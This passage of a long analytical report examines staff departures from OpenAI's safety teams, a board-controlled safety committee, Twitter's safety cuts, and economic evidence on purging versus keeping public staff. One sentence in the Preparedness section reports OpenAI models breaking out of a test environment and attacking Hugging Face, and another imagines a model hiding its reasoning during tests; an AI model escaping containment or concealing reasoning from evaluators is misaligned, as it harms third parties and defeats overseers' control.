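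WilmerHale concluded that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because they were concerned about product safety or the pace of development. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer in 2023, later said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. If she is right, the incident involved both trust and safety, which makes WilmerHale's distinction less clear. Her testimony does not establish that the directors knew about the incident when they voted, and she also said that she had wanted Altman to remain. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she feared the company would fall apart.

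Murati gave this evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its charitable structure. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict did not settle whether the old board had been right about Altman.

The WilmerHale review was large, and the lawyers heard from both sides. But Taylor and Summers had joined the board through the settlement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he should go would have meant reversing it. The published summary is also too short for outsiders to check the conclusions. Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). The summary contains no finding on whether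 any of these had occurred.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner worked on Superalignment, the team trying to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people.

Aschenbrenner gave his side to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and after a security incident he sent it to some of the directors. The company gave him a formal warning. When it later dismissed him, he said, managers told him the memo was a major reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

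The alleged leak was of a different document, a set of ideas about safety preparations that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said he had first checked it for sensitive material and that sharing such drafts was normal at the company. He said the passage OpenAI objected to was about planning for very advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, a date already in public discussion. He had not signed the letter supporting Altman during the board crisis, and he said the company also asked him about his conduct in that period and about his team's loyalty.

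OpenAI told the New York Times that the security concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

Both sides agree that he sent a document outside the company, but they disagree about whether it was confidential and whether sending it was the real reason for his dismissal. OpenAI says it was misconduct, while he says the company punished him for taking a warning to the board, which was the body entitled to hear it. The document itself would help to settle this, as would evidence of how OpenAI treated other researchers who had shared drafts. If he described the questions about loyalty accurately, they would tie his dismissal fairly directly to the events of November 2023, but his word is the only public evidence for them.

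### The end of Superalignment

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which was less than a year old. The company had promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power, but Obsolete cites a Fortune report that the team never received it.

Sutskever's departure has the clearest link to the change of board. He had voted to dismiss Altman, said he regretted it, and lost his board seat. According to Obsolete, he never returned to the office. The company did not dismiss him, and Altman wrote warmly about finding a way for him to continue, but his position was difficult.

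Leike gave a different reason, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The new board could have caused such a shift, but the success of ChatGPT, which came out a year before the crisis, could equally have caused it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024, later told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 remained, a loss of nearly half. Obsolete later overstated this as "more than half".

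The estimate comes from a former insider who knew the people concerned, and part of it can be checked because Goldman names ten who had left. They include John Schulman, a co-founder, and Collin Burns, whose appointment to the US testing centre two years later lasted only days. But when Kokotajlo gave the estimate, he had been gone for four months and had become a public critic of the company. The estimate also depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety. His 30 excluded staff who worked on the safety of existing products, and perhaps some new recruits.

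The number alone also doesn't show that the departures were unusual, because AI researchers change jobs often. Obsolete's author checked four papers from 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of their 29 OpenAI authors were still at the company in late 2024. If those people left at a steady rate over five years, about 30 per cent went each year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about six people in eight months. Kokotajlo's group lost more than twice as many over roughly that period. The comparison is rough, partly because several of the paper authors left together to found Anthropic, but it suggests that ordinary turnover doesn't fully explain the departures.

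Kokotajlo thought the board crisis was part of the reason staff left OpenAI. He said the removal of directors who cared about AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal", but his own concerns had begun earlier, and he did not claim to know why everyone else had left. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up". OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate about risk.

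Many of these people might have left even under the old board. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI years before the crisis, reportedly after trying to push Altman out over safety, though Anthropic disputes that account. If the dispute about safety caused both the boardroom fight and the resignations, the change of board may not have caused them.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the wider world were prepared for very capable systems. He resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI. In his farewell message, which Obsolete reproduces, he said his main reason was that he could publish more freely outside the company. He thought it was reasonable for a company to set some limits on publication, but wrote that they "have become too much" for him. OpenAI offered to support his independent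 work.

Brundage resigned, and OpenAI then split up his team. Its economists moved under the new chief economist, and the others joined various teams. Some of its projects went to a new group called Mission Alignment.

Obsolete suggests that Brundage left partly because OpenAI was planning to become a more conventional for-profit company. The timing fits, but Brundage did not say so. He was among the first to sign the letter calling for Altman's return, which makes him an unlikely target for a purge of Altman's opponents.

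OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted about 16 months. Altman announced it in September 2024, with Joshua Achiam in charge, to promote the company's stated aim that AGI should benefit everyone. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams in early 2026 and gave Achiam the title of "chief futurist". Mission Alignment did little to replace Superalignment, which did technical research on controlling AI systems, though press accounts often call it Superalignment's successor.

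Achiam had a new title but no team, and he resigned that summer. Gizmodo noted that his resignation came a few days before news of another departure. It suggests, but does not prove, that the new post had reduced his influence.

The dissolution came about four months after the October 2025 restructuring, but Platformer's account does not link the two.

### Safety inside research

Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems at OpenAI since 2024, told colleagues in a memo in summer 2026 that he was leaving, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her.

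The public evidence indicates that Heidecke resigned. Press accounts differ on whether the reorganisation prompted his departure or coincided with it, and none quotes him about this. They also do not describe any change of control that summer, although OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had also left after less than a year, and that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July. Several commercial executives left in the same period, so the turnover extended beyond safety staff.

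In a memo obtained by WIRED, Chen defended the merger by writing that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. A tester who sees a model only in the week before release can do little except object. If she works alongside the researchers during training, she may find a dangerous ability while there is still time to change the training data. She also hears about awkward results that nobody would report to another department.

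Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The same tester now depends for her pay and promotion on people whose main task is to finish the model. She may hesitate to write that it is unsafe, or she may word the finding more gently, and nobody outside the department need ever know. (The Next Web counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.)

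Chen's argument is strong for the work of making models safer, which benefits from closeness to the researchers. It is much weaker for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, because testers may have to contradict their own managers. A company could integrate the work of improving safety and keep the release decision separate. At OpenAI, much depends on whether Jain can take an unwelcome result to the board without Glaese's consent, which is unclear from the published parts of the memo. Glaese previously led alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, but her successor might have no background in safety.

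### The Preparedness dispute

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons, and designed ways to contain the danger. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI did this only weeks after its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

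OpenAI denied the Financial Times report, which the newspaper did not withdraw. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin for *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain, whom it now called its head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) repeats the same statement, so it is not independent confirmation.

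The two sides' accounts differ less than the headlines suggest, and under either one OpenAI reassigned the staff. Both say that senior staff in separate teams now handle separate risks, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to lead Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI to work on self-improving AI.

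The remaining disagreement is about whether a team still exists. An organisation chart showing a unit called Preparedness with its own head, staff and budget would mostly settle this. OpenAI did not name a head of Preparedness in its statement, which gives some support to the Financial Times's account, but a company can reasonably call a group of specialists under one executive a team.

Constantin's larger concern is that no single team now sees all the risks together. One group might find that a model can break into networks, and another that it hides its reasoning during tests. Each finding might be tolerable alone, but the two together would be alarming. Under the new arrangement, the person responsible for combining such findings seems to be Jain, who also runs the rest of safety.

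Preparedness had already lost two leaders to reassignment. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to other work in July 2024. He had quit during the board crisis and come back with Altman, so disloyalty to Altman is unlikely to explain the move. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, went to work on healthcare. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela was excited about the new area, and that the company had put all safety governance under an internal Safety Advisory Group, which Agarwal chaired. Three heads have been reassigned in about two years and Agarwal is now gone too, so much of the knowledge of how earlier decisions were made has dispersed, even without a dismissal.

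### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI set up a safety and security committee of its board in May 2024, just after it dissolved its Superalignment team. At first the committee could only make recommendations. The company's restructuring in October 2025 gave it firmer authority, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, asked for commitments before letting the plan go ahead.

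Under those terms the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can replace the directors of the for-profit company. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is not a director of the company but may attend its board meetings as an observer. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

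This partly answers the critics of the merger, because the final power to stop a release lies outside the research department. It is also harder to undo than an ordinary company policy, because OpenAI made the commitments to two public officials. But a part-time committee can act only on what it learns, and the company's own staff run most of the tests. The power to halt a release does not by itself protect an evaluator whose result would justify a halt. If her managers soften that result, the committee may never see a reason to act.

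### Twitter after its acquisition

Twitter is an example of a fast and open change of control. Musk completed his purchase on October 27, 2022, immediately dismissed the top executives, and cut about half the staff a week later. In mid-November he emailed the remaining employees, demanding that they commit to "extremely hardcore" work. Anyone who did not click "yes" by the next day would leave with three months' pay.

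The company treated those who did not click as having resigned. One of them, a procurement manager in Ireland, disputed this. Irish law requires an employer to justify a dismissal, and the Workplace Relations Commission decided in 2024 that he had not resigned and that Twitter had unfairly dismissed him. It awarded him about €550,000. Safety staff had received the same email.

The company, by then called X Corp., later had to give staffing figures to Australia's online safety regulator. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, the number of trust and safety staff worldwide had fallen by a third since the acquisition. The number of safety engineers had fallen by 80 per cent, of directly employed moderators by more than half, and of public policy staff by almost 80 per cent.

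The overall figure does not show the most serious loss, which is of the engineers who built and maintained the tests. In the hypothetical body of 200, a cut of a third would remove 67 people. Those could include 24 of the 30 engineers and 43 of the other 170 staff. The body would still have 133 staff, but only six engineers to keep its tests running.

These figures are better evidence than anything available on OpenAI's safety teams, because the employer supplied them in response to a regulator's legal demand. But they do not separate dismissals from resignations, or show that Musk singled out safety staff. He told the BBC in April 2023 that the whole workforce had fallen from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, a cut of roughly 80 per cent, so safety engineers left at about the same rate as other staff. That looks more like a drastic cut in costs than a purge of people who moderated content,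 although Musk had strongly criticised the old moderation policies and may have welcomed both the savings and the loss of moderators.

### Who leaves and who speaks

Most of OpenAI's staff work in California, where employment is normally at will, meaning either side can end it at any time without giving a reason. The law bars dismissal on some grounds, such as race, and protects some whistleblower disclosures. But it gives an evaluator no general right to see the case against her or to answer it, so the dispute over Aschenbrenner never had to go before anyone with the power to decide it.

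California courts also refuse to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. A dissatisfied researcher can therefore resign and join a rival within days, as several members of Superalignment more or less did when they went to Anthropic. Managers who want a critic gone may not need to dismiss her, because she may well accept another offer if they reduce her computing time or close her team. Her departure will then count as voluntary.

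Equity makes leaving more expensive. Technology companies pay staff partly in shares or similar units that vest, or are earned in stages, over several years. An employee who leaves loses any units that have not vested. She should be able to keep the vested ones, but while the company is private she can usually sell them only in sales it organises, so she still depends on its goodwill.

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed, or risk losing vested equity. According to Obsolete, the practice went back to at least 2019. It became public because Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave details to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who reported them in Vox. He has said he risked losing about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

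Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers over equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and told former employees that it would not enforce them, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

A researcher might have $1.2 million in vested units and $900,000 still to vest. If she resigned, she would lose the $900,000 whether or not she criticised OpenAI. Under the old agreement, she could also have lost the $1.2 million if she kept her freedom to criticise the company. People with savings or unusually strong views were more likely to give up the money, so OpenAI's public critics before May 2024 were not a representative sample of those who had left. Some of those who stayed silent may have been content,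 and others may have needed the money to support their children.

Former staff are still bound by confidentiality agreements, which every AI company needs to protect real secrets, such as training methods that a rival could copy. But a former evaluator who wants to explain why she thought a test was inadequate may have to describe the test, and she cannot be sure which details the company would treat as confidential. A lawyer will usually advise her to say less. A new board that wants to know why its predecessor's safety staff left should therefore, before asking, release them in writing from any promise that would keep them from speaking openly to the board.

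## Weighing removal against retention

Outsiders can count some of the people who left the US testing centre and OpenAI's safety teams, but not the tests that went unrun afterwards. A new leadership has to estimate that loss before removing staff and compare it with the harm some of them might do if they stayed. Economists have measured similar effects of removing and keeping staff in schools, large companies and government purchasing offices, but these differ considerably from an AI evaluation body, so the results apply only partly.

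### Two expected losses

An oversight body's leaders can make two mistakes about an evaluator. They can remove her when she is neither compromised nor obstructive, and lose her work and what she knows. Or they can keep her when she is compromised or obstructive, and she may then hide a dangerous result, pass on a developer's secrets or stall work she dislikes.

Let p be the chance that a staff member is unsound, L the loss from removing her if she is sound, and H the harm from keeping her if she is not. Keeping her has an expected loss of p × H, and removing her has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. Removal is better when p is greater than L ÷ (L + H).

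If removing a sound evaluator would lose the body a year of work, and keeping an unsound one would do as much harm as losing three years, the threshold for removal is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25 per cent. The leadership should then remove an evaluator only if it puts the chance that she is unsound above that figure. If keeping an unsound evaluator did as much harm as losing 99 years of work, the threshold would fall to 1 per cent.

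The answer therefore depends heavily on H, which nobody can measure. A minister who imagines an evaluator hiding a model's catastrophic ability can set H so high that the slightest suspicion justifies dismissal. But dismissing an evaluator who would have found that ability could lead to the same catastrophe, so it belongs in L as well. If he counts it in only one of the two, he has largely decided the case before examining it.

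The formula is also too simple in some ways. It assumes that the replacement will be sound, though the leadership may know less about her than about the person she replaces. It compares removal only with leaving everything as it is, but limiting someone's access might prevent most of the harm while doing much less damage. It also includes only the institution's interests. If a leadership removes everyone with a 30 per cent chance of being unsound, it will be wrong about seven people in ten, and the formula leaves out their claim to fair treatment.

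The leadership can estimate much of L from the body's own files. It can look up how long the last ten vacancies lasted, how long security clearances took, how many months passed before a recruit could run a test alone, and how many people can do each kind of test. It is harder to estimate how many colleagues would resign in protest, or how much a departing evaluator knows but has not written down.

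Before a review, p and H are mostly guesses. Investigators can usually improve the estimate of p for misconduct, but much less for concealed loyalties. Obstruction falls somewhere in between, because managers have records of missed deadlines and refused instructions, but someone who runs a test slowly may be doing it carefully rather than obstructing.

So a new leadership can usually estimate what it would lose by removing people better than what it would gain. It still shouldn't necessarily keep everyone, since H may be large even though it is uncertain, but it has good reason to gather information about individuals. If a review raises p for one evaluator from 5 to 60 per cent and lowers it for nine others almost to zero, the right decisions become fairly clear even if people still disagree about H.

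### Brazilian schools after a change of mayor

Some of the best evidence on the harm done by replacing staff comes from Brazil, where mayors run most primary schools and have considerable freedom to choose their staff. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, compared municipalities where the ruling party narrowly lost an election with those where it narrowly won. Chance largely decides very close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Comparing all municipalities would be misleading, because voters may remove a mayor whose schools are already getting worse.

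*Political turnover and education quality in Brazil* (American Economic Association, 2022) reports that pupils in municipalities with a new ruling party scored lower a year after the election, by roughly 0.08 standard deviations in fourth grade and 0.05 in eighth grade. A drop of 0.08 would take a pupil from the middle of the national ranking to about the 47th percentile. That is a small change for one child, but it affected whole municipalities.

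In Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco's (2018) working paper of the same title, a change of party raised the share of schools with a new headmaster by 28 percentage points and the share of teachers new to their school by about 11 points. The number of teachers per school did not change, and spending on education did not fall. So pupils did worse even though the municipality had filled the posts.

The drop was partly due to the newcomers' weaker qualifications. Headmasters had 1.8 years less experience in the role, and fewer teachers had degrees. But these differences were too small to explain the whole drop. Staff in the affected schools also reported less training, fewer meetings and less collaboration, which suggests that the upheaval itself also did damage.

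The economists tested their explanation by looking at schools in the same municipalities that were outside the mayor's control. Test scores there did not fall significantly, and headmasters kept their jobs at the usual rate. A local recession or crime wave would have affected those schools too. In the schools the mayor did control, scores fell whether the winning party was on the left or the right. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results with minor computational differences.

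Replacing staff is less certainly linked to lower test scores than a change of party is. A change of party raised the headmaster replacement rate by 39 percentage points in poorer municipalities and 13 in richer ones, but Akhtari and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' falls in test scores. If replacement caused the whole drop, scores should have fallen further in the poorer municipalities. The researchers suggest that scores there were already so low that they had less room to fall. They also could not tell which teachers had left by choice.

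An AI evaluation body would probably lose more from each departure than Brazilian municipalities did. They could fill posts within months, and they seem to have done so largely by moving teachers between schools, which kept the teachers' knowledge in the system. If a specialist in testing models for biological risks leaves for a developer, the government may have nobody to replace her. But an AI body that hires on merit could avoid the part of the loss that came from weaker appointments in Brazil. Either way, full staffing a year after a purge would not show that the work had recovered.

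### German companies after 1933

After the Nazis took power in January 1933, German companies forced out their managers of Jewish origin, including Christians with a single Jewish grandparent. This was persecution, not vetting, and the Nazis later murdered some of these managers. Share prices reflect very little of that harm. But because the companies removed the managers for reasons unrelated to their work, the case gives an unusually clear measure of what an organisation loses when it removes sound people.

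For *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (2021), Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger collected the names and qualifications of senior managers at 655 companies listed on the Berlin stock exchange. Managers of Jewish origin held 15.8 per cent of senior posts in 1932 and practically none by 1938. The economists compared companies by how many such managers they had in 1932, because a struggling company might have dismissed people sooner, which would have confused cause and effect.

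Share prices at the two groups of companies moved together before 1933 and diverged afterwards. The average affected company lost 22 per cent of its senior managers, and its share price fell by about 10 per cent relative to unaffected companies. The gap was still there in 1943, when the data end. Dividends fell by about 7.5 per cent, and the return on assets by 4.1 percentage points.

The loss of the managers themselves is the most likely cause of the effect on these companies. Anti-Semitism could also have hurt them through boycotts or official hostility, but Huber and colleagues found that the effect remained among companies the regime favoured and did not change when they accounted for which companies the public regarded as Jewish.

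The companies hired replacements, but five years later they still had fewer university-educated managers and fewer connections to other companies than before, relative to companies that had lost nobody. Share prices fell only where the expelled managers had accounted for a large proportion of the university-educated managers or of the connections. They did not fall at companies that had mainly lost people with long experience. Graduate training in science and engineering mattered only in technical industries.

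A new leadership should therefore ask which skills and outside relationships it would lose with each person, especially at a testing centre that depends on developers' cooperation. The result on experience is a weaker guide because it concerns years in senior management, whereas an experienced evaluator may be the only person who knows why a test gives false alarms.

The damage would probably last as long at a public body, although the 10 per cent figure does not apply because a public body has no share price. Large companies could recruit from the whole German market for managers, yet after five years they still had not matched the people they had lost. Iraq's ministries had a comparable problem after de-Baathification removed many experienced administrators. A small technical body that pays less than the companies it tests is unlikely to find replacements more easily.

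### When staff and leaders disagree

Keeping everyone has drawbacks too, even if nobody is compromised. US presidents replace their political appointees but leave the career civil service largely alone, so at any time many officials work for a president whose party they oppose. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, measured how this affects their work.

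The economists linked federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 to voter registrations and to about 1.08 million government contracts handled by more than 15,000 procurement officers. These officers choose suppliers and monitor the work, and it is easy to detect when a contract runs over budget. The economists compared each officer's contracts from years when the president belonged to her party with those from years when he did not, so the results can't be explained by one party attracting better officers.

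When the president was from the other party, an officer's contracts overran by about 1 per cent more of their initial value. This made the average overrun of 18.6 per cent about 6 per cent worse. On a $1 million contract, it would add roughly $11,000 to a $186,000 overrun. The effect was larger for contracts above $25,000 and too small to detect reliably below that. The longer contracts were also later. The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans.

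Managers had not given the mismatched officers harder contracts or more of them, and promotion did not depend more on performance in one period than in the other. Spenkuch and colleagues think morale is the most likely explanation. In a large survey of federal staff, employees who were more likely to be Democrats reported more effort, and more attachment to their department's mission, under Democratic presidents. This evidence is weaker than the contract data because the survey is anonymous, and the economists had to infer each person's party from sex, minority status and department.

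The economists compared the same officer at different times, not an officer with her replacement, so their results do not by themselves justify replacing the president's opponents. A replacement would share the president's politics but know nothing about the contract. In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2019) used unplanned staff changes caused by employees' deaths to estimate how much competence matters in the same kind of work. More competent offices had fewer delays, smaller overruns and fewer renegotiations, apparently in large part because people in them cooperated well. A purge would put both competence and cooperation at risk to recover about 1 per cent of contract value.

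The mismatch is also temporary. An officer who works less well under one president works better under the next, whereas a government that replaces its staff at each election has to keep training new people. An average over thousands of officers also doesn't show how any one of them performed, and some of the mismatched officers presumably worked as hard as ever.

Leaders may be able to improve morale without removing anyone. In the survey, staff who shared the president's politics also reported more constructive feedback from their supervisors and more trust. The economists could not tell whether the staff or the supervisors had changed their behaviour. If the supervisors had, new leaders could recover some of the loss by treating inherited staff better.

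The effect could be larger in an AI evaluation body, since it was concentrated in complex work where an official's own effort and judgement matter most. It could also be smaller, because an evaluator registered with the opposing party may still agree with the new leadership about how to test AI models and care a great deal about finding dangerous abilities. But if the new leadership ends the testing she joined to do, her motivation may suffer whichever party she supports.

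None of this evidence measures sabotage. Spenkuch and colleagues cite press reports that staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency refused to comply with orders and leaked confidential information during the first Trump administration. They also recall that in 2020 a health department spokesman accused scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention of running a "resistance unit". Those scientists disagreed with the administration about its public messages on Covid-19. An investigator can check whether someone refused an order, but the spokesman made his accusation during a policy dispute.

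### Known collaborators and secret ones

The political scientist Monika Nalepa argues that new democracies often focus on the wrong people. Her book *After Authoritarianism* distinguishes purges, which dismiss people who served the old regime openly, from measures such as lustration and truth commissions, which uncover people who worked for it in secret. Cambridge University Press' page for the book calls these measures "transparency mechanisms". In a 2022 post on the blog The Page 99 Test, she writes that revealing secret collaboration does more for democratic stability than punishing people whose crimes everyone already knows about.

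Her reason is that a minister who once informed for the secret police can be blackmailed by anyone able to prove it, whereas one who was openly a party official has no such secret to hide. *Can Transitional Justice Improve the Quality of Representation in New Democracies?* (Ang and Nalepa 2019) illustrates this with Lech Wałęsa, the dissident who became president of Poland in 1990. In 2016 the widow of a former secret police chief produced a file recording that Wałęsa had been an informer from 1970 to 1976, which he denies. The police chief might have used the file to influence him while he was president. There is no evidence that he did, but many Poles began to wonder whose interests Wałęsa had served.

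Ang and Nalepa model this formally with two players, a politician and the former officer who handled him. The officer demands a change of policy and threatens to publish the politician's file. The politician doesn't know whether the file still exists. Let a be the distance between the policies the two men want, F the politician's loss if the file comes out, and π the chance that the officer has it. In the simplest case, the officer makes his demand whether or not he has the file and accepts no compromise. The politician then loses a² by giving in and π × F on average by refusing, so he gives in when a² is smaller than π × F.

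Suppose a is 6 and F is 100. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the officer has the file, the politician's expected loss is 50 if he refuses and 36 if he gives in, so he gives in. Thorough lustration opens the archives and leaves fewer secrets in private hands. If this lowers the chance to 10 per cent, his expected loss from refusing is only 10, and he can do what his voters want.

The penalty for exposure matters as much as the chance of it. The more severely the public punishes former collaborators, the more a blackmailer can demand. Ang and Nalepa call this ironic, because a country that threatens to punish every secret collaborator severely but doesn't open the files gives the old secret police more influence over its politicians.

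The book tests the theory on 84 countries that had become democracies since 1946. It compares how severe lustration was in each country over time with whether political parties there competed on policy programmes or on favours and personalities, and presents the comparison as evidence that lustration improves representation. PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, finds the book's case for separating secret from open collaborators compelling. The statistical evidence needs more caution, because countries decide for themselves whether to open their files, and those with stronger courts and parties may be more willing to do so. Successful blackmail also leaves no public record, so only its supposed consequences can be tested.

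For an AI oversight body, the distinction between known and secret ties is more useful than the estimates. Suppose one evaluator was a well-known ally of the previous minister, and another secretly took $20,000 from a developer whose model he was testing. The developer can threaten to expose the second evaluator whenever it needs a favourable result, but nobody can blackmail the first over a connection everyone knows about. A new leadership that purged the previous minister's allies would remove the first evaluator and keep the second, and might promote him because he seemed to have no ties.

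The model also suggests a problem with dismissing everyone found to have an undeclared tie. An evaluator with a minor one, perhaps a consulting fee she forgot to report, would have a strong reason to hide it and do what the company asks. If she could report it and face a lesser penalty, the company would lose most of its hold over her.

The comparison is limited because lustration lets voters judge a politician's past, whereas an evaluator answers to an employer. Publishing her name could end her career in a field where most specialists know one another, so exposure would be nearly as severe as dismissal. But public exposure may not be necessary. If the threat is that someone will tell her employer, she can remove it by telling her employer first, in confidence.

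### Months of lost testing

The invented body of 200 staff can show how quickly the losses from removal grow. In this example, 60 of the staff are specialists who can design and run evaluations, including the 30 engineers who keep the tests working. The other 140 handle law, policy, security and administration. The hiring times below are also assumptions, and a real body should replace them with figures from its own records.

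The first replacements arrive nine months after specialists leave, because the body has to advertise, interview and obtain security clearances. Each recruit works at half speed for the first six months, which loses three months of work, and takes up a quarter of an experienced colleague's time over the same period, which loses another month and a half. The body can take on only ten recruits every three months, because the remaining specialists have to select and train them.

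If 10 of the body's 60 specialists go, it loses 90 specialist-months to vacancies, 30 to slow starts and 15 to training. The total of 135 equals a little over two months of work by the full team. If 40 go, the last ten replacements arrive only after 18 months, and the body loses 540 specialist-months to vacancies, 120 to slow starts and 60 to training. The total of 720 equals a year of work by the full team, and is more than five times the loss from 10 departures, although only four times as many specialists go.

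| First replacements arrive after | Specialist-months lost if 10 go | Specialist-months lost if 40 go |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 75 | 480 |
| 9 months | 135 | 720 |
| 15 months | 195 | 960 |

Faster hiring reduces the loss, but even if the first recruits arrive after three months, the body loses eight months of the full team's work by removing 40 specialists. The table also does not include anyone who resigns because of the removals.

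Suppose each evaluation of a new model takes ten specialists two months. The full team can run six evaluations at once, but with 40 specialists gone, it can run only two for the first nine months. If developers submitted five models in the same month during that period, three would have to wait. If the American AI Security Act became law, the developers of those three could eventually release them without a government test.

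On the nine-month assumption, each of the 10 departures means 13.5 months of lost work, or about 28 per cent of a four-year term. An evaluator's disagreement with the leadership would therefore have to reduce her useful work by more than about 28 per cent before replacing her increased the work done over the term, even if her successor had no disagreements. The 6 per cent rise in cost overruns in the procurement results is not the same as a 6 per cent loss of work, but it gives little reason to expect a loss of 28 per cent.

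Removing someone who is compromised is different, because the harm she could do may far outweigh the loss of 13.5 months of work. Suppose 4 of the 40 were compromised and the leadership removed all 40 to be sure of getting them. It would lose 180 specialist-months of work for each compromised person. If a review identified those four and the leadership removed only them, it would lose 13.5 specialist-months for each, plus the time the review took. The review could take two months of the entire team's time and still save most of the year that would be lost by removing everyone.

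As at Twitter, the loss also depends on which specialists go. If only three of the 60 can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, losing two of them would remove only about 3 per cent of the specialists. The third would have to run those tests alone and train both successors, with nobody qualified to check her results.

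## Choosing whom to examine: rank, membership or conduct

A new leadership that wants to find a few compromised staff without losing many others has to decide whom to examine. It can select people by the post they held, an organisation they belonged to, or what they did. This choice largely determines how many cases there will be and what kinds of mistakes the reviewers will make.

A vetting body can use a criterion to choose whom to examine or to decide whom to dismiss. Questioning every former department head takes an afternoon of an innocent one's time, but dismissing them all may end that person's career. Much of the damage in Iraq and Ukraine came from dismissing people on a rough criterion that was fit only for choosing whom to question.

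### Costs, errors and signals

Rank is easy to check because personnel files show who held which post and when. A clerk can settle most cases in minutes. The errors come from the list of posts, which includes the department head who spent years obstructing abuses and omits the junior officer who committed them. Staff who stay learn that accepting a senior post under one leadership puts them at risk under the next, so some of the ablest may turn down promotion.

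A leadership can reduce the harm from such errors by limiting what the rule forbids. *The Efficacy of Lustration Laws Within the Pyramid of Accountability* (Mallat, Shin and colleagues, 2014) describes the two lists used in Czechoslovakia's 1991 law. One named the past positions and activities that disqualified people, and the other named the offices they could not hold. Someone disqualified by the first list could still work for the state in a job that was not on the second.

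Membership is easy to check if the organisation's records survive. If they don't, investigators need questionnaires and witnesses, and the work increases quickly. When a membership test errs, it typically catches people who joined only to keep a job and misses those who did the regime's work without joining. Staff who remain also learn that good work will not protect members and that non-members are safe whatever they did.

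Judging staff by conduct takes far more work than judging them by rank or membership, because someone has to collect documents, question colleagues and hear the person's answer, which takes days or weeks for each case. The most common error is to miss people who behaved badly, because records disappear and colleagues keep quiet. But conduct is the only one of the three criteria that lets staff protect themselves by behaving well, provided the leadership defines misconduct before it looks at names. Otherwise the leadership can fit the definition to the people it already wants to remove.

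### Membership: denazification in the American zone

The Nazi party had more than eight million members by the end of the Second World War. In its zone of occupied Germany, the US Army began with mass dismissals. Under a directive of July 1945, it had to remove from important posts anyone who had joined the party before May 1937, on the theory that many later members had joined under pressure. Anyone who wanted an influential job had to complete a form of 131 questions, the *Fragebogen*, about family, education, military service and above all membership in Nazi organisations.

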